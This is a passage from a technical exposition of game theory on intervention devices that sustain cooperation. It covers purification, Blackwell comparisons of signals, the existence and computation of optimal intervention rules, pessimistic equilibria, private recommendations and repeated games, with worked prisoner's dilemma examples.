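A mixed equilibrium can approximate how people play even if nobody is exactly indifferent or deliberately randomises. John Harsanyi's purification theorem of 1973 is the standard answer to the objection that people rarely seem to be exactly indifferent and may not plausibly randomise in exact proportions. If players have slight private leanings towards one action or the other, each has a definite preference that others can't predict, and in most games the resulting frequencies are close to those of the mixed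 equilibrium.

Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, studies a class of exceptions. In his model, a designer makes an agent indifferent among several actions and relies on the agent to choose according to private information that does not affect the agent's own payoff. He proves that this fails for almost every agent once preferences vary privately by a realistic amount, because an agent who even slightly prefers one action will choose it whatever the information is.

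An intervention rule needs no such information, but its design still affects whether purification works. Under the rule with k₁ = 6/7 and k₀ = 0, a player gains from cooperating if the other cooperates less than half the time, and from defecting if the other cooperates more often, so behaviour moves towards the target. If each player has a private taste for defecting, worth between 0 and 0.05 with all values equally likely, the players cooperate 47% of the time instead of 50%.

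A rule with k₂ = 1, k₁ = 3/4 and k₀ = 3/8 makes each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever the other does, since 3 = 4 × 3/4 and 0.5 × 3/4 = 3/8. It sustains the 50% target with a slightly lower payoff, 1.69 per player instead of 1.71. But with the same tiny taste for defecting, both players always defect, and each gets 0.375.

Kandori and Obara's equilibrium seems vulnerable to Barton's criticism. If a player's best strategy doesn't depend on the other's state, the player has no reason to let their own past actions decide how they continue, yet the equilibrium requires them to do so. Barton concludes that non-trivial equilibria of this kind, called belief-free equilibria, cannot survive private variation in preferences when any private signals are conditionally independent. He sees more promise in equilibria where players' information changes what they believe about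 one another.

In repeated games, indifference also depends on how much players value the future. Cavounidis and colleagues require an equilibrium to work for all sufficiently patient players, rather than for one exact degree of patience. When monitoring is noisy but public, and players have no public randomising device, this requirement generically rules out every mixed profile that isn't already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. An intervention device avoids this problem because its punishment arrives within the same game, but its probabilities still have to be right. If k₁ is 0.8 instead of 6/7 (about 0.857), the rule no longer sustains the 50% target, and players cooperate two thirds of the time in the symmetric equilibrium.

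## Does better observation always sustain more?

A device with a better signal can sustain every action profile that a device with a worse signal can, if the worse signal is the better one with noise added and the manager can commit to any rule, including a random one. Without commitment, or if the players also learn more, better observation can do harm.

### Adding the noise back

Suppose one device observes a signal y and another observes a signal z. Then z is a garbling of y if one could produce z by looking at y and drawing z at random, with probabilities γ(z|y) that do not depend on what the players did:

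ρ′(z|a) = Σ γ(z|y) · ρ(y|a), summed over all signals y, for every action profile a.

The statistician David Blackwell introduced this comparison in the early 1950s, and economists call y more informative than z in Blackwell's sense. For example, suppose a careless messenger reports "good" after 96% of good signals and 36% of bad ones. In the two-player game, the chance of a good signal is 0.9 if neither player defects, 0.4 if one does and 0.1 if both do. The corresponding chances of a "good" report are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.42.

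If z is a garbling of y, a device that observes y can sustain every profile that a device observing z can sustain, with the same payoffs. To prove it, take any rule f′ that sustains α* using z. The device that observes y can draw an imaginary z with probabilities γ(z|y) and then do what f′ prescribes. This amounts to the rule

f(a₀|y) = Σ f′(a₀|z) · γ(z|y), summed over all signals z.

For any profile a, the overall probability that the device takes action a₀ is then

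Σ f(a₀|y) · ρ(y|a) = Σ f′(a₀|z) · ρ′(z|a), summed over y on the left and over z on the right,

which is the same as with the coarser signal. The two rules therefore induce the same game, with the same equilibria, pure and mixed. It follows that the manager's best payoff cannot fall when the signal improves in this sense.

With the messenger's signal, the best rule for (C,C) leaves the payoffs unchanged after every good report and after 23% of bad ones, and each player gets 2.77. A device that observes the original signal can achieve the same result by leaving the payoffs unchanged after 97% of good signals and 51% of bad ones. But this adds unnecessary noise, and the device's best rule gives each player 2.86.

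### What the proof needs

The manager has to commit to f because copying the other device may require a response the manager would not choose after seeing y.

The device must also be able to randomise. Suppose it can only fine both players exactly 1.8 or do nothing, and the target is (C,D). With the original signal, a fine after every bad signal sustains the target. The same rule fails with a sharper signal that is bad with probability 0, 0.625 or 1 when none, one or both players defect. Player 2 can then avoid an expected fine of 1.125 by cooperating, which lowers their payoff before fines by only 1. No other deterministic rule works either. If the device fines the players after 90% of bad signals and 10% of good ones, the probabilities of a fine are the same as under the original rule, so (C,D) is sustained.

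Comparing signals isolates the effect of better observation only if payoffs do not depend directly on the signal. In Park and van der Schaar's gatekeeper game, the signal is the quality of the service, so making high quality more likely under light use improves both the information and the service. The gain in payoffs then comes partly from the better service.

Finally, the two devices must have the same intervention capability. The device that listens for idle slots has less time to jam when it listens longer, so it can do worse despite observing better.

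### How the payoff from cooperation falls

The next table shows the best the shut-off device can do for (C,C), using the noisy-signal formula for t. As before, p is the chance of a good signal when both players cooperate, and q is the chance when one defects.

| p | q | p/q | Best t | Payoff at (C,C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 2.38 | 0.56 | 2.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.52 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 2.77 |
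| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.79 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 0 (and s = 0) | 0 |

Only p and q matter for (C,C), and for these two, each signal is a garbling of the one above it. The theorem therefore implies that the payoffs fall in this order, but not that they collapse at the end.

They collapse because no further punishment by the device would help. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, it already cuts all payoffs to zero after every bad signal. A cooperating player expects 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and a lone defector expects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so cooperation is only just a best reply. If p falls slightly, defection has the higher expected payoff. The device could also intervene after good signals, but this would scale both expected payoffs down by the same factor, so defection would still be better. Cooperation becomes a best reply again only when that factor is zero, which leaves every player with nothing.

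The manager's best payoff need not fall sharply, because the manager can target a different profile. Suppose p = 0.79, q = 0.6, and a good signal has probability 0.1 if both players defect. A device that shuts everything off after every bad signal and never after a good one sustains a mixed profile in which each player cooperates 87% of the time and gets 2.10. As p approaches 0.8 from below, the frequency of cooperation approaches 100% and the payoff approaches 2.4. A manager who considered only pure profiles could do no better than (C,D), with an average payoff of about 1.61.

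### Why many signals have no ranking

For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other. For example, suppose signal A has p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, and signal B has p = 0.8 and q = 0.4. A bad signal is 4 times as likely after a lone defection as after mutual cooperation under A, and 3 times as likely under B. A good signal is 1.5 times as likely after mutual cooperation as after a lone defection under A, and twice as likely under B. Garbling cannot strengthen a signal's strongest evidence of a lone defection or of mutual cooperation, so neither A nor B is a garbling of the other.

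Whether A or B is better depends on the game. With the usual payoffs, A sustains (C,C) at 2.77 and B at 2.67. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, sustaining (C,C) nontrivially would require a good signal to be at least 5/3 as likely under cooperation as under a lone defection. A would then sustain (C,C) only trivially, while B would still yield 2.5.

The converse of the theorem also fails, because a device can sustain everything another device can without having a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense. For instance, the device that counts defectors in the two-player game can sustain the same pure profiles as one that observes who defected.

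This extends beyond one game. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, examines it for an employer who pays a worker according to a noisy measure of the result, and settles a question that Holmström described as open in 1982. Blackwell's ordering covers decision-makers who may have any number of options after each signal. The employer chooses only a payment, so it is possible to rank some measures that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked.

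The same reasoning applies to a device that can only shut everything off or do nothing. Its rule sets a shut-off probability for each signal value, and the induced game depends only on the overall chance of a shut-off under each action profile. A signal makes possible a set of combinations of these chances, which Xia calls its zonotope. A device whose zonotope contains another's can reproduce every game that the other can induce. With two states of the world, one zonotope contains another only if the second signal is a garbling of the first, but with three or more this can happen without garbling. Here the states are the action profiles, and the two-player game has four.

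If payments have no limits and there are only two possible results, any measure that is at all informative can support the same actions as a perfect one.

Which measure makes full effort cheaper to obtain can depend on the worker's attitude to risk. In Xia's example, one measure is always informative and right 70% of the time, while the other is uninformative half the time and right 80% of the time when it is informative. If the worker cares only about average pay and payments cannot be negative, full effort costs 3.5 with the first measure and 2.67 with the second. If the worker dislikes risk (with utility equal to the square root of pay), the costs are 17.5 and 17.8, so the first measure is slightly cheaper.

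### The same result in repeated games and contracts

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proves that the set of pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs in a repeated game expands when the signal improves in Blackwell's sense. The game has no device that could add noise to the finer signal to reproduce the coarser one, so future payoffs have to be adjusted instead. After each finer signal, the players must expect an average of the payoffs that would have followed the coarser ones.

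*Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) shows that very patient players can benefit from a better signal even if they receive it only rarely, because they can ignore the periods without a signal and wait for one that allows a more efficient punishment. A device that acts only once cannot wait in this way. If it saw the players' exact actions 10% of the time and nothing otherwise, it could sustain (C,C) only at 1.2, far below the 2.86 it achieves with the noisy signal.

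With one principal and one agent, an additional signal cannot hurt, because the principal can always ignore it. By Holmström's informativeness principle, it lowers the cost of providing incentives unless the existing signals are sufficient for it, meaning that they already contain everything it could reveal about the agent's action. As Xia explains, Grossman and Hart showed in 1983 that a signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense makes incentives at least as cheap, provided that the agent's effort doesn't affect their attitude to risk. The principal could copy the coarser signal by paying at random, as the device does. But the principal can usually do better by replacing each random payment with a fixed one that the agent values equally, because an agent who dislikes risk accepts a lower average payment in return for certainty.

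The principle has exceptions. Harris and Raviv (1979) find that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk, because the agent can then bear all the risk, for instance by paying the principal a fixed sum and keeping the output. The players in the two-player game are also indifferent to risk, but such an arrangement is impossible with a device that can only destroy payoffs. In *Providing Certainty* (2026), a principal commits to a policy that benefits the agent only if the agent invests, and the principal gains nothing from making the policy depend on whether the agent invested.

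### When observing more does harm

In *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), Crémer shows that information that is better or easier to get can weaken incentives when the principal cannot fully commit. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss a worker if results are poor. An employer who sees only the results may well carry out the threat, since poor results suggest a poor worker. An employer who can easily find out that a good worker had bad luck will prefer to keep them, so the worker has less reason to work hard. The employer might therefore do better without easy access to this information. In *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), Crémer shows that restricting the flow of information can also give an agent stronger incentives to reveal private information.

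Even under a committed rule, players can end up worse off when they themselves learn more. Suppose a device observes actions exactly but can take away at most 30% of the payoffs, and a lone defector's payoff before intervention is 3 on half of all days and 5 on the others. Players who don't know which kind of day it is expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from defecting alone under the full 30% cut, so they cooperate and get 3. If they find out before acting, a lone defector gets 3.5 on the days when the payoff is 5, even after the full cut, and defection is better whatever the other player does and whatever the rule. Both players get 1 on those days, so their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.

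Similar cases occur in repeated games. Kim and Obara cite work by Kloosterman in which the set of equilibrium payoffs can shrink as players learn more about the next period's conditions before they act. *Information can wreck cooperation* (Kamada and Kominers, 2010) gives an example in which the set shrinks when players know more about what their opponents can observe.

Less sensitive signals can help even without such a change in what players know beforehand. *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) presents a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff set expands, and approaches full efficiency, as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions. This is consistent with Kandori's theorem, which covers only pure-strategy equilibria and signals that Blackwell's ordering can compare.

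### What a better signal is worth

Park and van der Schaar suggest comparing devices by the best performance each can achieve and what it costs to operate. In the two-player game, with q fixed at 0.6 and the chance of a good signal after two defections fixed at 0.1, raising p from 0.79 to 0.80 increases the manager's best payoff by 0.30, from 2.10 to 2.40. Raising p again to 0.81 adds only 0.05, and going from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.02. A small improvement raises the payoff most when p is just below the level at which full cooperation becomes sustainable.

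Such calculations are harder when the contract is complicated. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, point out that the informativeness principle shows that precision has benefits, but that these benefits are difficult to quantify and weigh against the costs.

*Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) studies a principal who sees the agent's action exactly but does not see the state, which the agent knows. The principal commits to a reaction to the agent's action and can first buy a signal about the state, at a price proportional to how much uncertainty the signal removes. If the signal's price is ignored, more information never raises the principal's expected cost.

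In one example, the principal starts out 75% sure that the first of two states holds. The expected cost is 2 without a signal and 1 if the principal knows the state. But complete information has a price of 2, twice what it saves. The best signal to buy leaves the principal either 87% sure of the first state or almost certain of the second, and reduces the total cost, including the price, to 1.88. The principal does better by letting the agent report the state. The agent also gains from revealing it in this example, so the principal learns it for free and the total cost falls to 1.

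If someone else has to gather the information, the principal must pay them enough to do it. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) studies a mediator who chooses how informative an investigation to run. If more informative investigations cost more and the mediator has no stake in the findings, the payment rises by exactly the additional cost. A mediator who benefits from the information will accept less.

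*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) considers a principal who chooses over time what to look for and how intensively, while the agent can reshape the evidence. It drops the assumption, used in the comparisons above, that a signal's probabilities depend on the players' actions but not on any effort to mislead the device.

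## Does a best pair of rule and profile always exist, and how is it found?

Comparing devices by the best payoff each can achieve makes sense only if a best payoff exists. One always exists with finitely many players, actions and signals, provided that mixed profiles count and that players choose the equilibrium the manager prefers. Otherwise, the manager may be able to improve on every rule. Even when a best pair of rule and profile exists, finding it can be very hard, though private recommendations to the players can make it much easier.

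### The existence proof

Park and van der Schaar prove existence for finite games in four steps.

First, the set E(f) of profiles that a rule f sustains is never empty. Once the manager has fixed f, the players face an ordinary finite game, and by Nash's theorem every such game has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one.

Second, equilibria survive in the limit. Suppose that a sequence of rules f₁, f₂, … approaches a rule f, that a sequence of profiles α₁, α₂, … approaches a profile α, and that each rule sustains the profile with the same number. Then f sustains α. Mathematicians express this by saying that E has a closed graph. It holds because each pair in the sequence satisfies the weak inequalities

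v_i(fₙ, αₙ) ≥ v_i(fₙ, a_i, αₙ,₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action a_i.

Both sides are sums of products of probabilities, so they change continuously. In the limit, the inequality may become an equality, but it can't reverse. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with the noisy signal and s = 1, (C,C) is an equilibrium at t = 0.5, 0.52 and 0.523. These values approach 11/21, where (C,C) is still an equilibrium, although defecting against a cooperator gives the same payoff as cooperating.

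The third step shows that w(f), the manager's payoff from the best profile that f sustains, is upper semicontinuous. This means that if rules fₙ approach f and their payoffs w(fₙ) approach a number L, then w(f) is at least L. Let αₙ be the manager's best profile among those that fₙ sustains. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, some subsequence of these profiles approaches a profile α. By the second step, f sustains α, and the manager's payoff from f and α is L. So w(f) is at least L.

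In the prisoner's dilemma with s = 1, w rises from 2.7 at t = 0 to 2.857 at t = 11/21. Just above t = 11/21, it drops to about 0.57 because defection is then better whatever the other player does. At t = 11/21 itself, w takes the higher value.

Finally, the set of rules is compact, meaning that every sequence of rules has a subsequence that converges to a rule in the set. This holds because a rule is a finite list of non-negative probabilities that sum to one after each signal, and a limit of such lists has the same form. Some sequence of rules fₙ has payoffs w(fₙ) that approach the supremum, the smallest number that no rule's payoff exceeds. A subsequence converges to a rule f, and by the third step w(f) is at least the supremum. So w(f) equals the supremum, and f and its best profile form an intervention equilibrium.

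The proof works whatever the manager wants and however much harm the device can do, but it needs mixed profiles. In matching pennies with a device that can only stay idle, no pure profile is an equilibrium, so a manager who considered only pure profiles would have no attainable pair.

### Infinite action sets

If the players have infinitely many actions and the device observes them exactly, there are infinitely many signals. A rule is then no longer a finite list of probabilities, so the last step of the proof doesn't apply. Park and van der Schaar avoid this problem by using extreme rules, which reduce the choice of a rule to the choice of a pure profile from E*, the set of sustainable ones. They assume that payoffs are continuous and that the device's action set is compact. In the published result, they assume only that each player's action set is a bounded subset of Euclidean space.

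That is not enough. Their proof shows that the limit of a sequence of sustainable profiles satisfies the same incentive constraints. But the players must also be able to choose this limit, which is guaranteed only if the action sets are closed, meaning that they contain their limit points.

A best pair can fail to exist even in a game with one player. Suppose the player picks a number a that is at least 0 and less than 1, and gets a payoff of 0 whatever the number is. The device can only stay idle, and the manager's payoff is a. The action set is bounded, the payoffs are continuous, and staying idle is the best device action for everyone. Every action is sustainable because the player is always indifferent. But for any action there is a higher one that gives the manager more, so no intervention equilibrium exists. If the player could also choose 1, that action and the idle rule would be the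 best pair.

The result needs a second correction because E* may be empty, in which case it has no best element even though it is closed and bounded. For example, matching pennies with an idle device meets all the published conditions and has closed action sets, but it has no pure equilibrium. The corrected result therefore requires closed and bounded action sets and at least one sustainable pure profile. The two-player resource-sharing game meets both conditions, since each player chooses a level between 0 and 12 inclusive and (4,4) is an equilibrium without intervention.

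Existence can also fail if the device has no upper limit on what it can pay or take away. In Rahman's game, a manager who wanted Friday to work with as little monitoring as possible could always monitor less and raise the reward, but with no monitoring Friday would shirk. Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Agent Contract Design beyond Binary Actions* that a principal who pays several agents according to noisy outcomes, and can send them private recommendations, may also have no best contract, even with finitely many actions and outcomes.

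### If the players choose a different equilibrium

The existence proof defines w(f) using the equilibrium that is best for the manager. This assumption matters even when there is only one player. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives the following game. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
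|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader commits to playing Up with probability 0.49, the follower prefers Right, and the leader gets 2.49. With probability 0.499, the leader gets 2.499. At exactly 0.5, the follower is indifferent. If the follower then chooses Right, the leader gets 2.5, the highest possible payoff. If the follower chooses Left, the leader gets only 0.5, and there is no best commitment.

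Game theorists call the solution with favourable choices a strong, or optimistic, Stackelberg equilibrium, and the one with unfavourable choices a weak, or pessimistic, one. An intervention equilibrium is the optimistic kind. Park and van der Schaar, however, use "strong intervention equilibrium" for something closer to the opposite, a best pair in which the profile is the only equilibrium under its rule.

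In the prisoner's dilemma, the best rule for (C,C) has s = 1 and t = 0.524, but (D,D) is also an equilibrium under that rule and gives each player only 0.57. To make (C,C) the only equilibrium, the manager must make cooperation the better reply to defection too:

0.5(0.4s + 0.6t) > 0.1s + 0.9t, which simplifies to t < s/6.

Cooperation is then better whatever the other player does. With s = 1, each player gets 2.7 + 0.3t, which approaches 2.75 as t approaches 1/6. At t = 1/6, a player facing a defector is indifferent, so (D,D) is an equilibrium again, with a payoff of 0.25. For a manager who plans for the worst equilibrium, the payoff therefore falls from almost 2.75 to 0.25 at t = 1/6, where the maximum would otherwise be. Unlike w, this worst-case payoff takes the lower value at the jump, so it is not upper semicontinuous, and there is no best rule.

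The missing maximum hardly matters in practice, since the rule with t = 0.16 already guarantees 2.748. That rule would be the best one if the device could only use probabilities that are multiples of 1%. Requiring a single equilibrium matters more, because it lowers each player's payoff by at least 0.107, or just under 4%.

A middle course is to suppose that a player who is unsure what the other will do treats cooperation and defection as equally likely. Cooperation is then the better reply if t is below 4/9, a condition that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk dominance.

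| What the manager assumes | Values of t that work (s = 1) | Highest payoff per player | Can a rule reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players choose the manager's preferred equilibrium | Up to 11/21 | 2.857 | Yes |
| Players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium | Below 4/9 | 2.833 | No, but it can come arbitrarily close |
| Players may choose any equilibrium | Below 1/6 | 2.75 | No, but it can come arbitrarily close |

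The middle assumption seems a sensible compromise. It lowers each player's payoff by only 0.024, and (C,C) no longer depends entirely on the manager's recommendation. At t = 0.524, a player who doubts even slightly that the other will cooperate does better to defect.

When the manager observes actions exactly, guaranteeing cooperation need not lower payoffs. The lenient rule described earlier makes (C,C) the only equilibrium and still gives each player 3. The manager can punish defection more than necessary because cooperating players are never punished. With a noisy signal they sometimes are, so the manager wants to set t as high as possible, which pushes it to the boundary where the second equilibrium appears.

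*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) gives a similar example for a leader who commits to a mixed action. The leader's payoff is 5 + 5ρ, where ρ is the probability of one of the leader's two actions. But once ρ reaches 1/2, the followers have a second equilibrium that gives the leader only 1. So a pessimistic leader can get arbitrarily close to 7.5 but can't reach it.

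They also show that the difference between optimism and pessimism can be arbitrarily large. In one version of their second example, an optimistic leader chooses ρ = 1/2 and expects 200, while a pessimistic leader chooses ρ = 1 and gets 100. If the optimistic leader misses 1/2 by even a tiny amount, the equilibrium worth 200 disappears and the payoff is about 50.

### Unique equilibria in teams

Economists have studied the same problem for teams whose members receive rewards if a joint project succeeds. Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that a principal who wants hard work to be the only equilibrium may have to pay identical workers differently. If one worker's reward is high enough that working is worthwhile even when everyone else shirks, the others can count on that worker's effort, so smaller rewards may be enough for them.

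The idea also works in the prisoner's dilemma if the device can cancel each player's payoff separately. Suppose it leaves player 1's payoff alone after just under 1/6 of bad signals. Player 1 then cooperates whatever player 2 does. Player 2 knows this, so the device can leave player 2's payoff alone more often, after just under 11/21 of bad signals, and mutual cooperation is still the only equilibrium. Player 1 gets almost 2.75 and player 2 almost 2.857, for an average of about 2.80. That is better than using the lower rate for both players, but it is unfair to player 1. There is still no best rule, because the payoffs can approach these limits but not reach them.

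Marina Halac, Ilan Kremer and Winter extend the question by letting the principal also choose how to monitor, for instance which groups of workers to assess jointly. A manager who could choose the device's monitoring technology would face a similar problem.

In general, how much payoff the principal must give up for a guarantee depends on how the players' efforts combine. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) study contracts that give each agent a fixed share of the team's reward in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*. Returns diminish when an action adds less if the agents are already taking more of the other actions. In that case, for any contract and any pure equilibrium under it, the researchers can compute another contract under which every equilibrium gives the principal at least a fixed fraction of the original payoff. The fraction doesn't depend on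 the number of agents. They obtain the new contract by scaling the agents' shares, much as the manager in the prisoner's dilemma strengthens incentives by lowering t.

Their guarantee even covers coarse correlated equilibria, a broad class of outcomes in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one action and ignoring all recommendations. This is useful because players who learn from experience often reach such outcomes rather than a Nash equilibrium. But the guarantee fails for a somewhat larger class of rewards, called XOS, where the worst equilibrium can be far worse than the best under every good contract.

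### Searching profile by profile

For a fixed target profile, one linear programme finds the best rule. If only pure profiles matter, the manager can solve one programme for each profile and choose the best result. In the prisoner's dilemma with the noisy signal, the best profile is (C,C), with a payoff of 2.857.

Mixed profiles do no better in this game. Apart from a complete shut-off, a rule can make both players willing to randomise only if t is between s/6 and 11s/21. Each player then gets the same payoff as from always cooperating, which is below 2.857 because the other player sometimes defects and t is below 11/21. So (C,C) with s = 1 and t = 11/21 is the intervention equilibrium.

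The number of pure profiles grows quickly with the number of players. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million profiles. But a table of the game's payoffs has just as many cells, so computer scientists still consider the method efficient relative to the size of the input.

With mixed profiles, there are infinitely many targets, and the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The simplest proof uses a device that can only stay idle. The manager then has no rule to choose and only needs to find the players' Nash equilibrium that is best for the manager, which is already NP-hard with two players. Conitzer and Korzhyk point out that even approximating the best payoff is hard.

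Much of the difficulty is deciding which actions the players should mix. In a two-player game with a known rule, linear programming can find an equilibrium once we know the set of actions each player uses with positive probability. But if each player has ten actions, there are over a million combinations of these sets to check. When the rule is also unknown, the constraints are no longer linear even for one combination.

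Giving the manager more power doesn't necessarily make the best rule easier to find. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a manager, called the leader, who sees the exact outcome and can promise payments that depend on it. With two followers, finding the best commitment is NP-hard even if the leader has only one action. The proof turns a known hard problem about networks into a game. In that problem, the network's points fall into two groups, and one must decide whether it is possible to choose k points from each group so that every chosen point in one is linked to every chosen point in the other. In the game, each follower picks a point from one group, and an equilibrium that is good for the leader exists only if such a choice is possible.

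Planning for the worst equilibrium is hard even if the players never randomise. Coniglio and colleagues show that the optimistic problem with pure replies is easy, since one linear programme per profile solves it. The pessimistic problem is NP-hard with two followers, and with three or more even a rough approximation is hard to find. In the games they construct, the followers have r possible pure equilibria, and every non-empty subset of these is left by some commitment, so the leader may have to consider 2ʳ − 1 cases. These results also apply to intervention rules, because a leader who commits to a mixed action is a special case of a manager whose device observes nothing.

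*Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti, 2017) applies global optimisation to the optimistic problem with mixed replies. This can find exact solutions but is not guaranteed to be fast, so the paper also gives a faster heuristic that may miss the best solution.

### Private recommendations

The problem becomes much easier if the manager can choose the players' recommendations jointly at random and tell each player only their own. This idea comes from Roger Myerson's 1982 work on coordination mechanisms. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) restates his two main results for a single agent. First, by the revelation principle, the manager loses nothing by considering only schemes that recommend actions (and ask for any private information) and give the agent no reason to disobey or lie. Second, if all the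 sets involved are finite, a single linear programme finds the best scheme.

For an intervention game, let μ(a) be the probability that the manager recommends the profile a. Suppose the device knows the recommendations, so that its response f(a₀|a,y) can depend on them as well as on the signal. Expected payoffs then contain products of μ and f, but one can replace each product with a single unknown:

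q(a₀,a,y) = μ(a) · f(a₀|a,y).

The manager's expected payoff is linear in these unknowns:

Σ ρ(y|a) · u₀(a₀,a,y) · q(a₀,a,y), summed over all a₀, a and y.

So are the incentive constraints. A player i who receives the recommendation a_i must not gain by playing some other action b_i:

Σ [ρ(y|a) · u_i(a₀,a,y) − ρ(y|b_i,a₋ᵢ) · u_i(a₀,b_i,a₋ᵢ,y)] · q(a₀,a,y) ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the device's actions, the signals and the other players' recommendations. The remaining conditions are that the unknowns are non-negative, that the q's for each a and y sum to μ(a), and that the μ's sum to one. The two-player game has 20 unknowns and four incentive constraints.

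Dividing q(a₀,a,y) by μ(a) recovers the device's rule. If μ(a) is zero, all the matching q's are zero too, so no part of the solution is lost. If payments have no upper limit, however, the variable for probability times payment can be positive even when the probability is zero, which would mean an infinite payment after a recommendation that the manager never makes. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore cap the payments. Their capped programme gets as close to the supremum as desired, and they can still solve it efficiently.

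In the prisoner's dilemma with the noisy signal, private recommendations do not raise the players' payoffs. The programme's solution is again to recommend (C,C) every time, which gives each player 2.857. Telling a player to defect lowers the average payoff by more than any reduction in mistaken shut-offs could raise it.

They do help in the gatekeeper game when light use by both users gives a 0.94 chance of high quality. The public coin toss that assigns one user the heavy role gives an average of 4.51, and the solution to the linear programme gives 4.55. In that solution, the manager recommends light use to both users 52% of the time and otherwise recommends heavy use to just one of them, chosen at random. The gatekeeper always stops the service after low quality and never after high quality.

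A user who receives the recommendation "light" believes there is a 69% chance that the other will choose light use, the same as in the best independent mixture, and so is just willing to obey. But the users never both choose heavy use, whereas they do so about 10% of the time when they randomise independently. The recommendations must stay private, because a user who knew that the other had also received "light" would expect 4.70 from obeying and 4.76 from switching to heavy use.

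Conitzer and Korzhyk illustrate the same point with the manager of a wildlife refuge, a lion and a photographer. The manager wants the lion to come out at one of two places, and would like even more to be there too. The lion wants to avoid people and can always hide. The photographer wants to find the lion, but would rather stay at home than fail. The manager's best plan is to choose a place to visit by tossing a coin, send the lion to the other one, and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion is then safe, and the photographer has only an even chance of guessing where it is, which is not enough to make the trip worthwhile. The manager gets a payoff of 1 from this plan, but could get at most 0.5 by committing to an independent mixed action, because the lion would have to hide half the time to keep the photographer at home.

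The gain from such schemes can be much larger. Cacciamani and colleagues construct a case in which a contract with private recommendations is better for the principal than any ordinary contract by an arbitrarily large factor. Dütting and colleagues find that the advantage is limited in teams with diminishing returns, where the best coarse correlated equilibrium under any contract gives the principal at most a constant multiple of what the best pure equilibrium gives. For general rewards, even independent randomisation can have an unlimited advantage over pure equilibria when there are only four agents.

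Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that private recommendations also make the problem they study computationally easy. Solving a single linear programme gives the leader's best combination of actions, payments and recommendations for any number of followers, although the problem without recommendations is NP-hard with two followers.

All these schemes still rely on the players to follow the recommendations, although the players could settle on another equilibrium. The players must also trust that the manager draws the recommendations with the announced probabilities. Cacciamani and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may be unwilling to take part in such a complicated arrangement.

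The linear programme also requires the device to observe the manager's recommendation. If it observes only the signal, its response must be the same for all recommendations. The products of μ and f then can't vary independently, so the problem is linear only if μ or f is already fixed. This causes no difficulty in the gatekeeper game, because the best response depends only on the quality of the service.

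## Can repetition replace the device when actions are seen exactly?

Players who meet only once need something outside the game, such as an intervention device, to change their incentives. When players expect to meet again and care enough about the future, the threat of punishment in later rounds can sustain cooperation without a device, provided they are willing to carry it out.

### Discounting and credible threats

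In a repeated game, the same players play the same game, called the stage game, period after period with no fixed end. When actions are seen exactly, each player knows what everyone did in earlier periods and can respond to it.

A player values a payoff t periods ahead at δᵗ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. It can also stand for the chance that the players will meet again. Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ turns it into an average, so a player who gets 3 in every period has an average payoff of 3.

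A Nash equilibrium of a repeated game may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those in which someone has deviated.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can impose when that player makes the best reply. No equilibrium can give the player an average payoff below this. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too.

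### Cooperation under the threat of defection

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later period, so cooperation is worthwhile if

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 1·δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

The threat is credible because (D,D) is an equilibrium of the stage game. It is also the harshest threat available because it holds the deviator to the minmax payoff. No other strategies can therefore sustain (C,C) in every period when δ is below 1/3.

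If we add a device that sees every action but can respond only from the next period on, it can shut off all payoffs forever after a defection. The condition then becomes 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ), so a discount factor of 1/4 is enough. Shorter punishments also work, but they require a higher discount factor.

| Length of punishment | Lowest δ if the players punish with (D,D) | Lowest δ if the device shuts payoffs off |
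|---|---|---|
| One period | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two periods | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Forever | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The device from the earlier sections responds within the same period, so the players need no patience if it is strong enough. A device that can take away only 20% of their payoffs is too weak by itself. But if it also takes 20% in every later period, and the players defect forever after a deviation, then cooperation requires only that

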